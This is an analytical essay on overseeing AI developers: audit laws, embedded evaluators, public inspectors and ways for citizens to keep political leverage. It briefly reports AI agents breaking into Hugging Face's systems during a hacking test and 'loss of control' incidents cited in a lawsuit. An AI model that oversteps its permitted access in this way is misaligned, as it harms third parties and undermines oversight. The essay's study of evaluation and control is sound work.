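Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private bodies a larger role. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that government set the outcomes AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to bring them about. Every company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete on cost and on the quality of their methods, and government would revoke the licence of any that missed the required outcomes.

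For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum number of crashes per million miles. One private regulator could inspect the software while another monitored every car remotely, and the government would only need to know which regulator's cars had fewer crashes. Private regulators could also pay higher salaries than a ministry can and update their methods without waiting for a new law.

The proposal has the same weakness as the rating agencies if companies choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on government licensing to prevent this, which works if the government can measure the outcome, but for rare disasters it often can't. Suppose the government will tolerate a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, but one regulator's clients run a 5% risk. The chance that nothing happens in five years is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the bad regulator would probably keep its licence and might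 well have the most clients.

Government would also need specialists of its own to check the private regulators, even though it would have fewer organisations to watch than if it regulated every company directly.

### Three audit laws

California nearly tried a version of this idea. An early draft of its bill SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions, along with a later plan for a state commission to write audit standards, before the bill became law in September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

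The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors, known as independent verification organisations. Developers do not have to hire these auditors. In a lawsuit, an audit that meets the criteria is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws to register with the same agency starting in 2029. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires annual audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

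| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Who selects the auditor? | The developer | The audited company, from a register | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer, at market rates | The audited company, at a "reasonable" rate | The developer |
| Who licenses the auditor? | A state agency, after judging its expertise | A state agency, which registers it without endorsing it | Nobody, though the law sets qualifications |
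| Who can remove the auditor? | The agency can end its designation | The agency can strike it off the register | The developer can hire another |
| Known supporters | Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such organisations | BABL AI, an audit firm; the Transparency Coalition | OpenAI and Anthropic |

All three laws leave R in the formula high, because a developer that dislikes an honest report can choose a different auditor next time. SB 813 forbids auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result. In Illinois, the auditor may not hold a financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*. These provisions prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to please the developer.

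AB 1405 also became weaker on the revolving door. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore apply to the company as soon as she delivers her report. The prospect of similar jobs may have made patent examiners lenient. The bill is stricter about moves in the other direction, since a person who was responsible for a system at a company cannot audit it for the next 12 months.

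AB 1405 requires auditors to list what they could not check, but the report goes to the company and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Illinois requires a redacted version to be public within 30 days, so outsiders can compare it with the company's later behaviour. However, auditors mainly check whether the developer complied with the law and its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

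ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly backed the Illinois bill. My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others. Those amendments are evidence of influence, but an audit law without clear qualifications for auditors would have been worse for the public too. Support for AB 1405 was also partly self-interested, since an audit firm gains from rules that make audits more credible. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version because it thought agreed standards should come before a register.

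Illinois could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the auditor itself. It could add the price of the audit to the fees it already charges large developers to cover the cost of running the law. It may also need higher penalties. The maximum of $3 million per violation is 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.015% for one that takes in $20 billion.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

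While states were passing these laws, the companies also made promises. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and both companies then signed the White House accord, which included a commitment to external audits.

The case for such access is that many risks arise long before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and hoped to become an embedded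 evaluator, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion. Still, the timing of the incident supports its argument.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News, relaying TechCrunch) reports that the team has company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are much better than those of METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, where the company could redact anything that was not already public.

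Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's staff may work carefully, but an unfavourable finding could cost their employer far more than the evaluation fee.

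OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

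Critics found the access much narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that there are no standards yet for such work, and that it expects to expand access over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

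Apollo obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable even when access is poor, because readers can tell a thorough search that found no problems from an incomplete one.

Evaluators who take no money from a company may still depend on it in other ways. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney. METR used a model from the same family as the attackers to help analyse the evidence. METR still published damaging findings, but a poorer evaluator could not have replaced the free access if OpenAI had withdrawn it.

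The companies chose these evaluators, set the scope and can decline to renew the arrangement. A court does not need the companies' consent, and a lawsuit lets a state demand documents that no embedded evaluator could insist on seeing. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general described as showing a "loss of control".

### Experts on the public payroll

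Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. But those inspectors work for the government and have a legal right to the banks' records.

The closest public equivalent in AI is the UK's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 to test advanced models. It recruited researchers from leading AI companies and universities. In 2024, it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Ministers can therefore get technical advice from people who do not depend on AI companies for future work.

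The institute has offered technical staff up to about £145,000 a year, a very high salary for the British civil service but well below what leading AI companies pay. It can compete partly because the work is interesting and gives researchers influence over policy.

Access is a bigger problem, because the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. A company that disliked the institute's findings could delay or restrict the next test. A statutory right of access would remove this threat at little cost.

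Limits on later employment involve a harder choice. Senior British civil servants may need permission to take a new job for up to two years after they leave, and others for one year. The government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 on condition that he not lobby the British government for them until two years after leaving office.

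A long unpaid wait would discourage many good researchers from joining the institute, but paying them to wait would solve this. If 20 people left for AI companies each year and each received £145,000 for a year away from the industry, the cost would be £2.9 million a year. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent more than that on lobbying in Washington in a single quarter.

Public inspectors can still be captured. Carmen Segarra, a New York Federal Reserve examiner placed at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded her colleagues. Recordings released in 2014 seemed to show them reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed rejected her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit over her firing. Rotating inspectors between companies every year or two would make close loyalties less likely, though inspectors would know each company less well.

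Governments also have their own interests. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. A government that wants a company's investment may not welcome a frightening report about that company's models, so the institute's head should be able to publish without a minister's approval.

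### A third party at the table

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a safeguard that does not depend on choosing the right inspector. They wanted regulators to cooperate with companies that try to obey the law and punish those that do not, starting with persuasion and escalating to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence. Cooperation saves both sides money, but it also brings officials close to the companies.

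Their answer was to give a public-interest group a formal role in enforcement, with three rights:

- to see all the information that the regulator sees;
- to sit at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate;
- to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

A company would then have to win over the group as well as the agency. Suppose it has a 40% chance of winning over each. If the two outcomes are independent, its chance of winning over both is 16%. The added protection shrinks if the group and the agency hire from the same small circle of experts or listen to the same arguments.

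The group could be captured too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its seat. An overzealous group might also block a reasonable compromise to impress its donors, or leak a trade secret, and a company that expected leaks would tell the regulator less. Confidentiality duties with real penalties would help, but they would also stop the group from warning its members about some of what it learned.

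In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, and an amendment confirmed that the law gives private citizens no right to sue. Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal would instead let an association of hospitals, for example, read the full audit of a developer whose models might help hackers, attend the settlement talks, and go to court if the state accepted too weak a settlement. The association would still need money for its own experts.

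## How could citizens keep influence if their work counted for less?

A state that lets a hospital association challenge a weak settlement in court can also repeal the law that allows the challenge. If the state no longer needed its citizens' work and taxes, it would lose little by taking back almost anything it had granted them.

Proposals to protect citizens therefore differ in how much power they would give people, as well as in how generous they are. Some would provide only an income, which the payer could stop. Others would also let people refuse to cooperate, take part in decisions or own what produces the income.

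### Taxing the use of AI

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) recommend research on a "token tax". Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers usually charge by the token. With a 10% tax, a developer that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the customer's country, wherever the data centre was. A country that rents its AI from abroad could then collect some revenue from it.

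The cloud companies that run the models would check the number of tokens. If they couldn't, the developer would pay a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine the model itself. Irwin and colleagues concede that only the audits would work today, and these raise concerns about trade secrets. A company that ran an open model on its own computers might pay nothing. Foreign governments could also retaliate, as the United States threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services.

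The tax would apply only to final consumers, so a family would pay it on a chatbot subscription, but a company that replaced its support staff with a chatbot would not. Exempting businesses makes economic sense because taxing what they buy discourages investment, but it also exempts much of the AI that replaces workers.

The revenue would also be small at first. A 10% token tax would have needed $283 billion in taxable sales between October 2025 and April 2026 to replace 1% of the individual income and payroll taxes the US government collected in those seven months.

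Irwin and colleagues prefer a percentage tax on the bill for using a model over a tax on computing power, because a more efficient model can produce the same text with half the computing. But if competition halved the price, the revenue from their tax would also halve.

A token tax could even make the underlying problem worse. The paper itself warns that states funded by AI could come to resemble rentier states, and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. Its claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is exaggerated, but its concern about incentives doesn't depend on that claim. But passing the tax early would secure the government's income without obliging a later government to share it with citizens.

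A tax on consumers keeps the state dependent on people as customers, who could refuse to buy. This gives them little leverage if their money comes from the state, because the government would only be taxing back part of what it had paid them.

### How Alaska cut its dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a share of its oil wealth since 1982. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25% of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. Spending the fund's principal would require another amendment. An ordinary law set the annual dividend, using a formula that gave residents about half of the fund's average yearly income.

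In 2016 Alaska's legislature approved $1.362 billion for Permanent Fund dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it, and each resident received $1,022. Walker said the cut was necessary to preserve future dividends (Associated Press, 2017). State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. In *Wielechowski v. State*, Justice Winfree (2017) wrote for the state supreme court that the constitution protects money going into the fund but not the income it earns. Legislators therefore have to approve the dividend each year, and the governor can veto it.

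Politicians have since abandoned the formula and set the amount themselves, as Fortune (2025) reports. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but his election was not enough to restore them. His budget for 2026 included about $3,650 per person. Sabbatini's *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget* reports that this would have cost $2.4 billion and left a $1.5 billion deficit. The legislature agreed on $1,000 plus $200 to help with energy costs, and the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) confirms the total.

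Alaska has no personal income tax, so a larger dividend leaves less for schools and other services, and News From The States (2026) describes legislators openly divided over that choice. The dividend cuts therefore don't show a government abandoning people it no longer needs, but they do show how much the type of legal protection matters. The constitution protects the fund's principal, which is still there after 50 years, while the dividend formula was set in an ordinary law and failed once money was short.

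### Owning a share of the companies

Alaska's fund pays residents a dividend but gives them no say over the companies it invests in. A public fund for AI could have the same limitation. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies receiving major public research grants, computing power or contracts give 1–5% of their shares to a public fund. The fund would pay every citizen a dividend and support displaced workers, education and public services.

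A fund that owned 5% of companies worth a combined $10 trillion and paid out 4% of its value each year would distribute $20 billion a year, or about $59 for each of 340 million Americans. A meaningful income would require a much larger stake or much more valuable companies.

Someone would also have to cast the votes that come with the shares. If ministers did, the government would profit from the companies it regulated and have a reason to regulate them leniently. Citizens could hold the shares and vote directly, but poor people might have to sell theirs. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who went on to control large companies. A ban on selling would prevent this, but then people could not cash in their shares in an emergency or leave a badly run fund.

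### Choosing citizens by lot

A citizens' assembly gives people a part in decisions without requiring them to own anything or win an election. Organisers usually send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen households. They then draw members by lot from the people who accept, so that the assembly matches the population by age, sex, region and other characteristics. Members hear from experts, discuss the question over several weekends and vote on recommendations.

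Selecting participants by lottery makes it hard for a lobbyist to know in advance whom to win over. But if 20,000 people are invited and only 1,000 accept, the participants may be more interested in politics than the wider population, even if the organisers match its mix of ages and regions.

Ireland has the best-known citizens' assemblies. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a 2015 referendum. An assembly of 99 citizens and a judge later recommended replacing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018. The assemblies gave cautious politicians evidence that ordinary people would support reform after hearing both sides, though years of work by campaigners also helped bring about the changes.

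Voters have not approved every proposal. On the day they accepted same-sex marriage, they rejected the convention's proposal to let younger people run for president. In 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care that had grown out of a later assembly, after the government had changed the assembly's wording. A more recent assembly on drug use clearly influenced the national drugs strategy, but Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy, judged that influence to be only partial.

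### A machine that looks for agreement

Assemblies are expensive and involve only a few people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether AI could do part of a mediator's work. Their "Habermas Machine", built mainly at Google DeepMind, takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and works in four steps:

1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
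2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them.
3. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the top few, which the members rank themselves.
4. The members criticise the winner, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. This was a modest advantage over beginners, since the mediators were randomly chosen participants with some training and a promised bonus, rather than professionals.

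The machine also reduced disagreement. In one set of experiments, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side of the question rose from 23% before using it to 39% afterwards. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. But groups converged in much the same way when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation rather than from AI.

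On average, the machine's statements gave minority views at least as much weight as the minority's share of the group. People in the minority made up 29% of groups, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that this result holds only on average, and a particular minority could still lose its influence. The paper proposes a guarantee based on vetoes, under which a fifth of the group could rule out roughly the fifth of possible statements it liked least.

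Other language models appear to do worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarise 3,000 opinions on ten questions and found that they tended to leave out minority views. Another model scored the summaries, and its ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48), so the size of the problem is uncertain.

Tessler and colleagues also tried the machine with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for instance, rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change. The participants met online for three one-hour sessions and heard no experts, so they missed much of what a real assembly provides. The machine cannot check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may end up agreeing on it.

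Agreement may also be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with free discussion, which Habermas did not think should aim at consensus. People who disagree about abortion might learn more from an accurate account of why they disagree than from a statement they can all accept.

The machine can in principle handle hundreds of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore suggests that AI representatives could deliberate on people's behalf. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) gives reason for caution. In 1,980 discussions in groups of five, AI agents argued about as well as people by the usual measures of respect and justification. But they started with only about a third of the diversity of views in human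 assemblies, and their views then moved further apart, whereas people's usually move closer together. Telling the agents to play different characters did not fix this.

It also matters who controls the mediator. An assembly on AI regulation that used a system from Google would depend on a company with a large stake in the answer. Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern such tools. A public body could run its own version and publish every draft and predicted ranking, so participants could check how the system treated their views.

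### When the government ignores the answer

Governments can still ignore the results of better discussion. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly "without filter". The 150 members made 149 proposals. Macron rejected some outright, and his government weakened others. The members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10, but they had no legal means of challenging it.

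Most citizens' assemblies only advise governments, which can ignore them. Ireland's did better partly because the constitution can change only by referendum, so voters had the final say once the government had agreed to hold one. According to the Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Far Beyond Pub Talk*, the German city of Flensburg also plans to let residents vote in 2027 on selected recommendations from their assembly, and any they approve will become binding local law. Whoever selects the recommendations can still leave out those they find inconvenient.

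A permanent citizens' assembly could return to a proposal that the government had shelved, whereas a temporary one breaks up just as the government starts to respond. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, argues for planning from the start what will follow the first assembly. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens has set the topics for assemblies since 2019, and the parliament must give reasons if it rejects a recommendation. A government that did not need its citizens could still give a poor reason, or abolish the council.

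### Who would refuse an unlawful order?

One way to preserve the chance that someone will refuse an illegal order is to require human officials for the most serious uses of state power, such as shooting, arresting or evicting someone. Each official would need the legal right to refuse, as German soldiers have when an order would violate human dignity.

The official must also have time to make a real decision. A clerk who approves 400 automated recommendations a day provides little check on them. EU data protection law already restricts decisions made solely by computer. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score could itself count as such a decision if the lender relied on it heavily, even though the lender formally made the choice.

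Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a second remedy in *Law-Following AI* (2025): developers should design AI agents that refuse to break a core set of laws. They consider this especially important for agents that exercise government power. Otherwise, officials could replace people who might refuse illegal orders with perfectly obedient "AI henchmen".

However, replacing many people with copies of one AI model can make an unlawful order more likely to succeed, even if each copy is far more likely to refuse than each person was. In the earlier example, 100 people who each had a 5% chance of refusing would all obey only 0.6% of the time. Suppose 100 copies of a model that refuses 95% of unlawful orders replace them. If all the copies respond alike, the operation goes ahead 5% of the time, about eight times as often. An official who could reword the order 20 times would have about a 64% chance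 of getting it through, if each attempt were independent.

The government could also demand a version of the model that never refuses orders. A law might forbid this and let courts inspect the systems that police and soldiers use, but the government would have to let the inspectors in. But a developer that decided which orders its model would refuse could overrule an elected government, because lawyers often disagree about what is legal. Limiting refusals to clearly illegal orders, such as orders to fire on peaceful protesters or close parliament by force, would reduce this danger, though human officials would still have to judge less clear cases.

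### Slowing automation down

Slower automation would give citizens more time to win these protections. In October 2024, dockworkers closed ports along the US East and Gulf coasts for three days, and their next contract limited automation. They could insist on these limits because the ports still needed their labor.

Syed and colleagues propose a tax on automated production instead, which would rise when a company replaced workers and fall when it retrained them or created new kinds of jobs. They cite economic research that supports taxing robots as long as displaced workers cannot easily move to other work. But they have not tested their system on real companies, and the tax rate would depend on nine adjustments to a base rate. Companies would have a reason to lobby over each adjustment, and to claim they were helping workers when they were replacing them.

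Slowing automation also has an economic cost. In the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues, automation makes the economy 12% larger, so each year of delay could cost up to 12% of a year's output. Some of that money would have paid for medical care or higher wages. A country that slowed automation alone might also lose business to competitors abroad.

Slowing automation does not by itself preserve citizens' leverage for long. New Jersey has banned self-service petrol since 1949, so every filling station needs attendants. If they all went on strike, the state could lift the ban and drivers would fill their own tanks, as they do elsewhere in the country. The law protects the attendants' jobs but gives them little power, because nobody really needs their work. Delay therefore helps most if citizens use the time to secure lasting influence.

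### What should be hard to change

Any lasting protection has to be harder to withdraw than an ordinary law. The usual method is entrenchment, which means putting a rule in a constitution or requiring more than a simple majority to change it. But rules about AI need frequent revision. An entrenched test of AI systems' hacking ability, for example, would soon be useless. One option is to entrench citizens' means of correcting mistakes and keep the technical details easy to change.

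| | Hard to change | Open to revision |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Everyone's right to vote, and regular elections | Voting equipment, rules on AI in campaigns |
| Ownership | The fund's principal, and citizens' claim to a share of its income | Investments, and the yearly payment above a minimum |
| Force | Human responsibility for using force, and review by courts | Approved systems and how to test them |

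If officials set a hacking threshold too high, voters can elect people who will lower it. But citizens who lose the vote also lose the ordinary means of getting it back, and without leverage from their work they may have no other. Mistakes about voting rights are therefore much harder to undo than mistakes about thresholds, which justifies stronger safeguards against them.

The main objection to entrenchment is that it also protects mistakes. In 1983, 67% of Irish voters put the ban on abortion into the constitution. Removing it took 35 years, an assembly and another referendum. Alaska's founders similarly considered it a "fiscal evil" to reserve revenue for one purpose, Winfree recounts, because it would stop legislators and the governor from deciding each year what the state needed most. If the constitution had guaranteed the full dividend in 2026, Alaska would have had to find $2.4 billion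 in a budget of about $13 billion, regardless of the effect on its schools.

This is a strong argument against entrenching a detailed formula, but a weaker one against entrenching a minimum share. Alaska could, for example, guarantee residents a quarter of the fund's average yearly income and let legislators decide the rest. The minimum might still prove too high, so there has to be a way to change it.

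A high threshold for amending a constitution doesn't always stop a determined government. In Hungary, the Fidesz party won 53% of the vote in 2010 but 68% of the seats, and it used its two-thirds majority to adopt a new constitution the following year. Norway requires both a two-thirds majority and an election between the proposal of an amendment and the vote on it. Voters can then remove a parliament that proposes to weaken their rights, and can still correct a mistake within a few years.

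The same obstacles make a protection hard to win. After the court's ruling, Wielechowski said that Alaska needed to protect the dividend in its constitution, according to iNFOnews. An amendment would need the support of two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters. Legislators would have to give up some control over money they now fight over every spring, and they are more likely to do so while they still need something from the people asking for the change.
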